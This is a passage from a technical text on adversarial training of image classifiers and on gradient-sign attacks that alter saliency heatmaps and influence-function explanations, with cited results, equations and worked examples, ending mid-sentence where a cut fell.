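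The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ resembles L1 weight decay, which keeps weights small by adding a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. In adversarial training the penalty is inside the logarithm, so it matters less once the model has a large margin. In the earlier worked example, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ was 1.6 and $yz$ was 1.3, and the penalty raised the loss by 0.61. If $yz$ had been 6, it would have raised the loss by only about 0.01. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights at the same rate however large the margin is. This difference mattered for the maxout network on MNIST, which trained well on FGSM examples with $\epsilon=0.25$. With weight decay on its first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the network with an error rate above 5% on its training data.

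Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger adversarially trained network averaged 0.78% over five runs. When the trained network misclassified an attacked image, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

### Why 17.9% did not establish robustness

The network's 17.9% error rate is for the same one-step attack it trained on. An FGSM step is the worst perturbation for logistic regression, but it may be far from the worst for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report an iterated attack on this network.

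Their transfer test already showed a sign of trouble. FGSM examples computed on the original network gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 19.6%, only 1.7 points higher than examples computed on the trained network itself, so the difference was easy to overlook. But an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't, so the trained network's own gradient was not leading to its worst errors.

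Madry and colleagues set out what adversarial training should minimise:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization over the weights $\theta$. By Danskin's theorem, if the functions are smooth, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, taken at the worst perturbation, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. This justifies training on attacked images if the attack finds the maximum, but the theorem does not cover training on the output of a weaker attack.

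Kurakin and colleagues tested one-step training on ImageNet, using the one-step attack towards the least likely class. It cost less than one point of clean accuracy. At a budget of 16 levels the accuracies were as follows:

| Attack used in the test | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
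| Iterated, untargeted | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training barely helped against the iterated attacks, and the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against the untargeted version. A tester who ran only the first attack would conclude that training had solved most of the problem.

### Label leaking

FGSM sometimes makes a classifier more accurate, which an attack should never do. When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, their ImageNet network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% of attacked ones. They call this label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, and a single step changes the image in such a simple, predictable way that the network can learn to recognise the label from the change. The effect disappeared with one-step attacks that don't use the correct label, and with iterated attacks, whose output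 is more varied.

Their comparison of training methods supports this explanation. Networks trained on FGSM examples reached 79% to 85% accuracy under FGSM. Networks trained on perturbations computed from their own predicted labels reached only 40% to 43%, barely better than the 37% to 41% of an ordinary network. A predicted label is sometimes wrong, so a perturbation computed from it is a less reliable clue to the correct label.

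*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the same effect with perturbations made without the correct label, and so disputes that the label is necessary. It argues that one-step training bends the loss so sharply that, for some small budgets, the gradients at the clean and attacked images point in slightly opposed directions. The step then lowers the loss, as the full step does on the curve $J(t)$. Both mechanisms could well operate in the same network.

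Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing a test's perturbations from the predicted label, which is sensible but has a limited effect. When the model classifies an image correctly, the predicted and correct labels are the same, so the perturbation does not change. The substitution only stops the attack from correcting predictions that were already wrong. This removes the absurd figure of 88.7% but does not make the attack any stronger on images the model classifies correctly.

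Label leaking can also go unnoticed. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$, the adversarially trained maxout network from 2014 leaked the labels of 79 of the 10,000 test images, but the attack caused so many other errors that accuracy still fell.

### Gradient masking

A network can achieve a low loss on FGSM examples because its loss is low everywhere within the budget, which is real robustness. It can also do so because the loss surface near the image has become so curved that the gradient is misleading, and FGSM no longer finds the many places where the loss is high. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that one-step training can lead to this second outcome, which is a case of gradient masking. Unlike in the floating-point failure described above, where the gradient vanishes, the gradient here can be computed but points the wrong way.

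They compared an ordinary Inception v3 network with the one that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. The loss after a one-step attack was 19% of the loss after an iterated attack on the ordinary network, and 7% on the trained one. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so on the trained network the perturbations were nearly orthogonal. The length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the trained network's loss surface was not simply flat.

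A small change to the attack exposed the problem. It spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random signed step and the rest on a gradient-sign step from the new position:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(r),\qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}}=x'+(\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x',y)\big)$$

Here $r$ is random Gaussian noise. The attack still needs only one gradient. In the ImageNet tests it aimed at the least likely class, with a budget of 16/256 split equally between the two steps:

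| Attack | Error rate, ordinary network | Error rate, trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient-sign step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then gradient-sign step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient-sign steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the trained network, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient at the image. One-step perturbations transferred from an undefended Inception v4 network also worked better than the trained network's own, causing an error rate of 36.3% compared with 26.6%. Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations computed on the trained network were less effective against undefended networks, so training had weakened the attack itself, in addition to any resistance the network gained.

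Adding the random step to the training attack still left the network vulnerable to a multi-step attack when Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST. The network classified over 90% of images correctly under the randomised one-step attack, but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

Their proposed remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot distort. It reduced the worst error rate across 20 transferred attacks from 40.8% to 34.0% for an Inception v3 network and from 34.5% to 27.0% for a larger one. White-box attacks with several steps or a random start worked about as well as before. The method defends only against attackers who can't see the weights and rely on transfer.

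### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also set in suddenly. A model trained on one-step attacks may have real robustness for several epochs (passes through the training data) and then lose it within one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* and described accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% on the training data. Accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises, so a training log that records only FGSM accuracy doesn't reveal the failure.

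Wong and colleagues found that one-step training could work after all if each perturbation began at a random point within the budget. Starting from the unchanged image, taking too long a step, and some choices of learning rate and number of epochs all made a collapse more likely. As a safeguard, they measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped training when it fell.

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports CIFAR-10 runs in which random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Random starts also work less well at larger perturbation budgets. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), training with them gave 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack at 16/255, compared with 30.65% after training on 10-step PGD examples.

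Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead argue that random starts make the perturbations shorter, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. If the start is uniform within the budget, the step has length $\epsilon$, and the projection cuts off any excess, half of the values end up at the limit in size and the rest are spread evenly between zero and the limit. The perturbation is then on average about 82% as long as an FGSM step in the L2 norm. Their account also explains why training with random starts still collapses if the step is too long.

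Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, attribute the benefit to recovery from collapse. Their network with random starts collapsed after about 15,000 batches. They trained another network without random starts but used PGD examples for a few batches whenever a collapse began. This network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust.

### Where one-step training stands in 2026

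The many proposed remedies were hard to compare for years because each paper used its own networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than 20 methods with the same code, no extra data and three random seeds each. The table gives some results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), which follows the same protocol, gives the budget as 8/255. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's collection of attacks, and the last figure in its column is the standard deviation over the three runs.

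| Training method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM with random starts | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| N-FGSM (larger random starts) | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 min |
| GradAlign (penalty on differences between nearby gradients) | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| FGSM-PGI (starts from earlier perturbations) | 79.7% | 55.8% | 49.9% ± 0.1 | 44 min |
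| LIET (removes label information) | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| NuAT (penalty on differences between clean and attacked outputs) | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

The best one-step methods come within half a point of the 50.5% that PGD training with weight averaging scores under AutoAttack, in less than half the time. Pan and Yao also list PGD training without averaging, at 44.3%, but the 50.5% is the fair comparison because the one-step methods all used averaging. Pan and Yao developed LIET with two colleagues, so their benchmark, in which it does well, is not an independent test of it.

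Plain FGSM training may still collapse despite these figures. The benchmark keeps the version of each network that had the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so the 37.3% most likely comes from before the collapse. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.3 points between runs, which suggests that at least one run failed badly.

A method that works on one dataset may not work on another. NuAT fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and to 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. LIET reached 26.6% and 19.9%, about the same as PGD training with averaging (26.9% and 19.8%). Iterated attacks can also overestimate robustness. The SSAT method scored 51.5% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps but only 38.3% under AutoAttack.

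### Competing explanations of the collapse

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Lin and others on "abnormal" adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the clean images they come from. These become more frequent around a collapse, and training on them distorts the loss surface further. The full step on the curve $J(t)$ would produce such an example. This helps explain how the distortion reinforces itself, but less so how it begins. Training with a penalty on abnormal examples gave 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark, but only 1.9% on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, in tests by Teymourian and colleagues.

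Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that a network has learned to give when a certain trigger pattern appears. They argue that the FGSM perturbation contains a weak pattern typical of the correct class, and that the collapsed network relies on it. One of their networks, trained with random starts at 16/255, ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under 10-step PGD. When they added a term to the training loss that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation of its class, the collapse did not occur, and the final accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.76%. This is good evidence that class patterns contribute to the collapse, although a term that makes perturbations more varied might help for other reasons. Their explanation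 is similar to label leaking, in that the collapse happens when the network starts to depend on information about the correct class in the perturbation.

Zhao and colleagues also tried remedies from research on backdoors. Further training on clean images reversed the collapse only briefly. Penalising weights far from their layer's average kept training stable.

In Pan's plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 for all three random seeds. Within 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With a running average of the weights, PGD accuracy stayed at 44% to 46%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along this line, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. A loss that barely changes would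 not push the weights back, and Pan concludes that they simply drift.

The three accounts partly describe the same event, as seen in the attacked images, in what the network responds to, and in the weights, but they disagree about its cause. If responding to a trigger lowers the training loss, training should move towards the collapse, yet Pan found no lower loss at the end of the line. But Pan also concedes that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction and eventually pulls the average along with it. Something therefore seems to push the weights that way, and the trigger is a possible cause.

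Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Combined with a more elaborate one-step method, this reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. None of the four runs collapsed, though Pan notes that this is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset matters a great deal. With the same random seed, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% and a threshold of 10 to 7.94%. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training.

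### Choosing the step length during training

Training with a fixed step length may itself encourage the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network trained with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was high under FGSM at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to handle steps of roughly the trained length but not shorter ones, which they call epsilon overfitting. It would therefore look robust in a test at 8/255 but fragile in one at 2/255.

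Their method, SORA, adjusts the step length to the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient before a trial step, $p$ its sign, and $g'$ the gradient afterwards. The slope along the signed direction is $\|g\|_1$ before the step and $p^\top g'$ after it. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at

$$\frac{\text{trial step}}{1-p^\top g'/\|g\|_1}$$

On the curve $J(t)$, the slope is 3.6 at the start and $-4.4$ after the full step. The formula gives $1/(1+4.4/3.6)=0.45$, the exact location of the peak. SORA puts a fixed constant in the numerator, limits the result to twice the budget, and draws the step for each input value at random between zero and that length. It estimates the slopes from earlier batches, using gradients that training computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation.

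The cosine similarity between the two gradients also gives an early warning. In one FGSM training run, it began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM.

At 8/255, SORA reached 35.5% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for plain FGSM. Its lead was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it reached 18.6%, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM and 17.2% for the penalty on abnormal examples. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the longest permitted step, so its adaptive part hardly mattered. Pan and Yao's benchmark does not include SORA, so it is hard to rank against LIET or FGSM-PGI.

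### Symptoms and checks

Pan found that even an iterated attack can miss a collapse if it takes too few steps. Measured accuracy rose to 86% under three steps of 2/255, while 10-step PGD broke the network. Three steps of that size can't reach the edge of an 8/255 budget from the original image, and the attack can get stuck in the same distorted region as FGSM. A tester should therefore add steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling, then confirm the result with AutoAttack. The table lists the signs that call for a closer look.

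| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM is higher than on clean images | Label leaking or catastrophic overfitting | Compute the step from the predicted label, then run PGD |
| Accuracy under FGSM rises as the budget grows | The full step passes over adversarial examples | Try shorter steps and count any success |
| A random first step makes the attack much stronger | Gradient masking close to the image | Run PGD from several random starts |
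| Transferred perturbations do more damage than white-box ones | Gradient masking | Run PGD with more steps, and AutoAttack |
| PGD accuracy collapses within an epoch while FGSM accuracy stays high | Catastrophic overfitting | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and measure PGD accuracy every epoch |
| Accuracy under PGD is far above accuracy under AutoAttack | Masking that also misleads PGD | Report the AutoAttack figure and try other losses |
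| Many gradient entries are exactly zero | Floating-point failure | Rescale the logits or use a margin loss |

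## Turning the gradient sign on a heatmap

An attack on a heatmap takes the same signed steps as an attack on a prediction, but it follows the gradient of a measure of how much the heatmap has changed, instead of the gradient of the loss. The attacker also requires the predicted class to stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no earlier attack of this kind when they released theirs in 2017. They worried about users such as doctors, who might use the bright part of a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. Two scans could look identical and both be labeled "malignant", yet have heatmaps that highlight different places.

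### The new objective and the algorithm

Let $R(x)$ be the normalised heatmap, whose scores are all positive or zero and add up to 1. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(R(x),R(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{class}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{class}(x)$$

where $D$ measures how different the two heatmaps are. The class condition is either met or not, so it has no useful gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues ignore it while taking steps and apply it at the end:

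1. Compute the heatmap of the original image and note what $D$ needs from it, such as the positions of the brightest pixels.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the current image.
3. Add $\alpha$ times the sign of that gradient and project the image back into the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $P$ of them, keeping every image along the way.
5. Discard the images with a different predicted class, and return the one with the largest $D$ among the rest.

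The attack used 300 steps of half a level each, so a pixel can reach the edge of an 8-level budget after 16 steps. It uses the remaining steps to revise the direction of each change. A tester should also clip to the valid pixel range, as in any iterated attack, and count how many of the 300 resulting images pass step 5. If none pass, the attack has failed on the original image, even if the heatmaps changed completely.

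The 2019 paper by Ghorbani and colleagues has three versions of $D$, one more than the first release. In each formula, $x'$ is the current image.

- The top-k attack uses $D=-\sum_{i\in B}R_i(x')$, where $B$ contains the $k$ pixels with the highest scores in the original heatmap. It lowers their combined share of the importance.
- The mass-centre attack uses $D=\|C(x')-C(x)\|_2$, where $C$ is the average pixel position, weighted by the heatmap scores. If a heatmap gives 0.75 to a pixel in column 10 and 0.25 to one in column 30, its centre is at column 15. Swapping the two scores moves the centre to column 25.
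- The targeted attack uses $D=\sum_{i\in A}R_i(x')$, where $A$ is a region that the attacker chooses, for example a patch of background.

The mass-centre objective has no gradient at the first step, because the distance is zero at the original image and a norm is not differentiable at zero. The software may return zeros or an undefined value instead. Starting from a small random perturbation of the image avoids this.

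### The attack needs second derivatives

The simple gradient map is already a derivative of the class score $S$, so its own rate of change is a second derivative. For the top-k attack we can write the direction out. Let $s=\nabla_xS(x')$ be the gradient of the score, and let $q$ be the share of the importance that the pixels in $B$ currently have. Then

$$\nabla_{x'}D=\nabla_x^2S(x')\,v,\qquad v_j=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}{\|s\|_1}\big(q-\mathbf 1[j\in B]\big)$$

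The Hessian of the score, $\nabla_x^2S$, contains the second derivatives for every pair of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 23 billion entries. The program can compute the Hessian's product with $v$ without building the full matrix. It computes the heatmap with one backward pass, then runs another backward pass through that whole computation.

Attacking integrated gradients takes far more computing time than attacking the simple gradient map. Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the integral with 100 gradients, so 300 steps require 30,000 gradients for a single image, each with a further backward pass. This may be why *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) leaves ImageNet out of its attack experiments, on the grounds that such attacks don't scale to large images. The original attack did run on hundreds of ImageNet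 images, so the obstacle is computing time.

### A worked example with two inputs

The score $S=x_1x_2$ has gradient $(x_2,x_1)$, which is $(0.9,\,1.0)$ at the point $(1.0,\,0.9)$. Dividing the gradient by the sum of its entries gives the normalised map $(0.474,\,0.526)$, so the second input ranks first.

To attack the top feature, we lower its share, $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. This share falls if $x_1$ falls or $x_2$ rises, so the signed step subtracts from $x_1$ and adds to $x_2$. The table compares a step of 0.1 in this direction with a step of 0.1 that lowers the score.

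| Point | Score | Normalised map | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (1.0, 0.9) | 0.90 | (0.474, 0.526) | Second |
| Step against the top feature, (0.9, 1.0) | 0.90 | (0.526, 0.474) | First |
| Step against the score, (0.9, 0.8) | 0.72 | (0.471, 0.529) | Second |

Both steps change each input by 0.1. One reverses the importance ranking and leaves the score exactly the same, while the other lowers the score by a fifth and hardly affects the map. The score stays the same in the first case because it is symmetric, and in a real network it would usually move a little. The two inputs also started with almost equal importance, so a small change was enough to reverse their ranking, which makes the attack look more dramatic than it is.

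### Why ReLU networks give a zero gradient

This attack does nothing when applied directly to an ordinary ReLU network, because the gradient of a logit is constant within each region where the same ReLUs stay active, so the logit's second derivatives are zero there. The gradient map jumps to new values when the image crosses into another region, but the derivatives inside a region can't be used to locate its boundary. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the ReLU's second derivative as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at the bend.

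The attack therefore returns the original image, and the heatmap falsely appears perfectly robust, just as huge logits can make a model falsely appear robust to FGSM. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) reports the same obstacle for maps of a class probability. There the second derivatives aren't zero, because the softmax is curved, but they still contain no information about the next region. For integrated gradients, the factor $x_i-x'_i$, where $x'$ is the baseline, leaves a nonzero derivative that also contains no information about where ReLUs switch.

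Ghorbani and colleagues get around this by replacing every ReLU with a softplus while they compute the gradient. As Dombrowski and colleagues write it, with a parameter $\beta$ for the sharpness of the bend,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta t}\big)$$

The softplus has slope $\sigma(\beta t)=1/(1+e^{-\beta t})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, whereas the ReLU's slope jumps. Its second derivative is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta t)\,(1-\sigma(\beta t))$, which is positive everywhere. As $\beta$ grows, the softplus approaches the ReLU.

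| $\beta$ | Value at $t=0$ (0 for a ReLU) | Second derivative at $t=0$ | Second derivative at $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | $2\times10^{-20}$ |

With a small $\beta$, every unit contributes useful curvature, but the smoothed network differs noticeably from the real one. The two are nearly identical when $\beta$ is large, but then only units already close to switching affect the direction. An attack that fails at one $\beta$ may succeed at another, so trying several values makes sense.

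A small example shows how the substitution helps. Let $S=x_1+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)$ with $x_2=0.45$. The ReLU is off, so the gradient is $(1,0)$, the map assigns all the importance to the first input, and the derivative of the map is zero. With a softplus at $\beta=50$, the second gradient entry is about 0.23 and increases with $x_2$, so the signed step raises $x_2$. A step of 0.1 takes it to 0.55 and switches the ReLU on. On the original network, the gradient is now $(1,3)$ and the map is $(0.25,\,0.75)$, so the second input ranks first. The score rises by 0.15.

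The last step in that example, returning to the original network, is essential because results from the smoothed network alone would apply to a model that nobody uses. Dombrowski and colleagues test each finished image on the ReLU network, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that their images remain effective there. The predicted class also has to be checked on the original network. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* replaces the ReLU differently, smoothing the jump in its slope over a very small range during backpropagation.

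### One step against influence functions

For influence functions, the original one-step method carries over almost unchanged. In Koh and Liang's formula, only the gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z_t)$ depends on the test image. The rest is a fixed vector for each training example, $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. The influence is therefore an ordinary function of the test image, $I(z_i,z_t)=-\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top u_i$, and the best step for raising it under a linear approximation is

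$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}I(z_i,z_t)\big)$$

This is the FGSM formula with the influence in place of the loss. Ghorbani and colleagues reverse the step to lower the combined influence of the three training images that originally ranked highest:

$$\delta=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\sum_{i=1}^{3}I(z_i,z_t)\Big)=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\sum_{i=1}^{3}\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top u_i\Big)$$

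A footnote in their paper gives the last expression with a minus sign, which would raise $I$ as defined here. The minus sign is correct only under the opposite sign convention, where influence is the amount by which a training example lowers the loss. The safest check is to recompute the three influences after the step and see whether they fell.

They retrained only the last layer of their network, so $\theta$ contains only that layer's weights and the formula is easy to compute. The formula gives a gradient with respect to the features, the numbers that enter the last layer. Backpropagation then extends this gradient to the pixels, and the attack takes the sign of the pixel gradient.

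Restricting the weights to the last layer also helps explain why one step was enough. Suppose the last layer has a single logit. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features, $p$ the probability of the positive class, and $y$ either 1 or 0. The gradient with respect to the weights is $(p-y)\,\varphi(x)$, and so

$$I(z_i,z_t)=-(p-y)\;\varphi(x)^\top u_i$$

The factor $p-y$ is the same for every training image, so it can't change their order. The remaining factor, $\varphi(x)^\top u_i$, is linear in the features, so small changes to many features can add up, just as small changes to many pixels do in a linear classifier. The mapping from pixels to features is not linear, but earlier results on FGSM suggest that it is often close enough to linear over a short distance. This attack doesn't need softplus, because it differentiates once by weights and once by pixels, and that mixed derivative is generally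 nonzero in a ReLU network.

### Why the heatmap attacks took 300 steps

A heatmap attack on a ReLU network has no such linear part to exploit. The map changes only when units switch, and each switch alters the curvature that guides the next step. A direction computed at the original image can therefore become outdated quickly, as the loss gradient does when the loss surface is very curved. Taking many steps also produces many candidate images, which raises the chance that one has a very different heatmap but the same class.

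Ghorbani and colleagues did not compare one-step and iterated versions of the same heatmap attack, so the experiments don't show that 300 steps are necessary. Later studies used fewer. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) ran the top-k attack for 50 steps of one level on small images and 100 on larger flower photographs, with a budget of 8/255. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* used 200 steps. A tester should plot the change in the heatmap against the number of steps and continue until the curve levels off.

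A single step can change a heatmap if the attacker gets the direction from somewhere other than the gradient. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, find the class the model considers second most likely and take the image that the model assigns to that class with the most confidence. They compute its heatmap, select the values with the highest positive scores, and blend these values into the original image:

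$$x'_i=(1-a)\,x_i+a\,\bar x_i$$

Here $\bar x$ is the second image and $a$ is between 0.03 and 0.15. The attacker needs only predictions and explanations, not the weights. The attack changed the heatmaps of two ImageNet networks much more than Gaussian noise did, and it affected a vision transformer more than a ResNet-18. The budgets are not equivalent, however, because a blend of 0.03 changes a value by at most about 8 levels, while a blend of 0.15 can change it by 38. Pesce and colleagues acknowledge that their range includes quite visible changes.

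### Results on heatmaps

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet network, on 512 images that it classified correctly. They attacked three kinds of heatmap (the simple gradient map, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients) with budgets of up to 8 levels. Their baseline added or subtracted the full budget at random for each pixel. They compared the heatmaps before and after by rank correlation, which measures how well the heatmap keeps the order of all the pixels, and by how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

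At a budget of 8, random signs alone left fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. Two unrelated selections of 1,000 pixels from about 50,000 would share 2% by chance, so the heatmaps did keep some of their structure. Their overall shape also stayed largely intact. Much of the drop in overlap therefore seems to come from scores moving between neighbouring pixels, which is as much a weakness of the measure as of the heatmap.

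The top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered both measures much more than random signs did, and even a budget of 2 caused a substantial change. The two attacks did about equally well on these measures, but the mass-centre attack moved the bright area further, and its changes looked largest to people.

| Heatmap | Random signs, budget of 8 | Gradient-sign attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient map | Under 30% of the top 1,000 pixels remain | Far fewer remain |
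| DeepLIFT | Under 30% remain | Far fewer remain |
| Integrated gradients | Under 30% remain | Fewer remain, but this was the hardest method to attack |

Integrated gradients were also the most robust under random signs. This may be because they average the gradient over 100 points, so a perturbation has to change the gradient along much of the path from the baseline, whereas the simple gradient map depends on a single point. The factor $x_i-x'_i$ may also contribute, since it barely changes under a small perturbation and keeps part of the original pattern in the heatmap.

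Ghorbani and colleagues show the targeted attack only through examples, because it needs a suitable region for each image. They say that none of the attacks changed the predicted class or significantly changed the confidence. The claim about the class follows from step 5 of the algorithm, but the claim about confidence is hard to reconcile with their own illustrations. In one, the confidence in "llama" rose from 55.4% to 99.8%, and in another from 71.1% to 94.8%. In a third, of a monarch butterfly, it stayed at 99.9%. The butterfly is the most convincing example, because a heatmap may legitimately change if the model has become much more certain. A tester should report the change in confidence, or discard candidates whose confidence moves by more than a set amount.

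### Results on influence functions

For influence functions, Ghorbani and colleagues used an Inception v3 network pre-trained on ImageNet. They retrained its last layer on 1,000 photographs to separate roses from sunflowers, and the network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images. They then attacked 200 test images.

| Measure | Random signs | Gradient-sign step |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential training images | Generally unchanged | Only 2 of the top 5 remain, at a budget of 8 |
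| Rank correlation of all influences | 0.8 at a budget of about 10 | Close to zero |
| Average change in confidence at the largest budget | Below 1% | Below 5% |

The difference between the columns is much clearer here than for heatmaps, because random signs had little effect. In one example, the original explanation of a sunflower consisted of sunflowers and yellow petals. After the step, it consisted of pink and red roses, although the network was even more confident that the image showed a sunflower. Results varied between images, and Ghorbani and colleagues show one rose image with a rank correlation of 0.17 and another with −0.98, where the order of the training images almost completely reversed.

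Only the last layer was trained, so the training loss is convex, and a small penalty on the weights makes it strictly convex, as Koh and Liang's theory requires. Poor estimates of influence are therefore unlikely to have caused the failure. However, the results cover a single task with two classes and may not carry over to influence functions computed for all the layers of a network.

### The Hessian argument and its limits

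Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility of heatmaps by curvature. For a small perturbation, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla_xS(x+\delta)-\nabla_xS(x)\approx\nabla_x^2S(x)\,\delta$$

A linear score $w^\top x$ has gradient $w$ at every image and a Hessian of zero, so its heatmap can't change, although its predictions may be very easy to attack. Attacks on heatmaps therefore require some non-linearity, and the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM can't explain them.

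To show how dimension comes in, Ghorbani and colleagues add a single non-linear unit, $S=g(w^\top x)$. The gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and the relative change in its $i$-th entry is

$$\frac{\big(\nabla_x^2S\,\delta\big)_i}{\big(\nabla_xS\big)_i}=\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\,w^\top\delta$$

With $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the last factor becomes $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. If $w$ has a fixed L2 length and its entries are similar in size, the factor grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional inputs such as images make explanations fragile.

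The formula doesn't support that conclusion for the heatmaps they attacked. Its right-hand side does not contain $i$, so every importance changes by the same factor, and normalising the map removes that factor. The normalised map is $|w_i|/\|w\|_1$ at every image where the slope of $g$ isn't zero, regardless of the perturbation or the number of pixels. In the logistic regression example from earlier, with weights $(2,-1,3,-2)$, the FGSM step raised every entry of the gradient of the probability by 45%, and the normalised map was $(0.25,\,0.125,\,0.375,\,0.25)$ both before and after the step.

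The same distinction matters for a more recent claim in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that, for typical images, a small perturbation can change a gradient-based map of a ReLU network by an arbitrarily large amount while nearly preserving the prediction. The paper presents this as a summary of published constructions and gives no proof. The claim can't be true of normalised maps, because two sets of positive scores that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2 in the L1 norm.

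Their matching calculation for influence functions leaves out the term that matters most. For the loss $|y-g(w^\top x)|$, the gradient with respect to the weights is $g'(w^\top x)\,x$, apart from its sign. The full relative change in its $i$-th entry is

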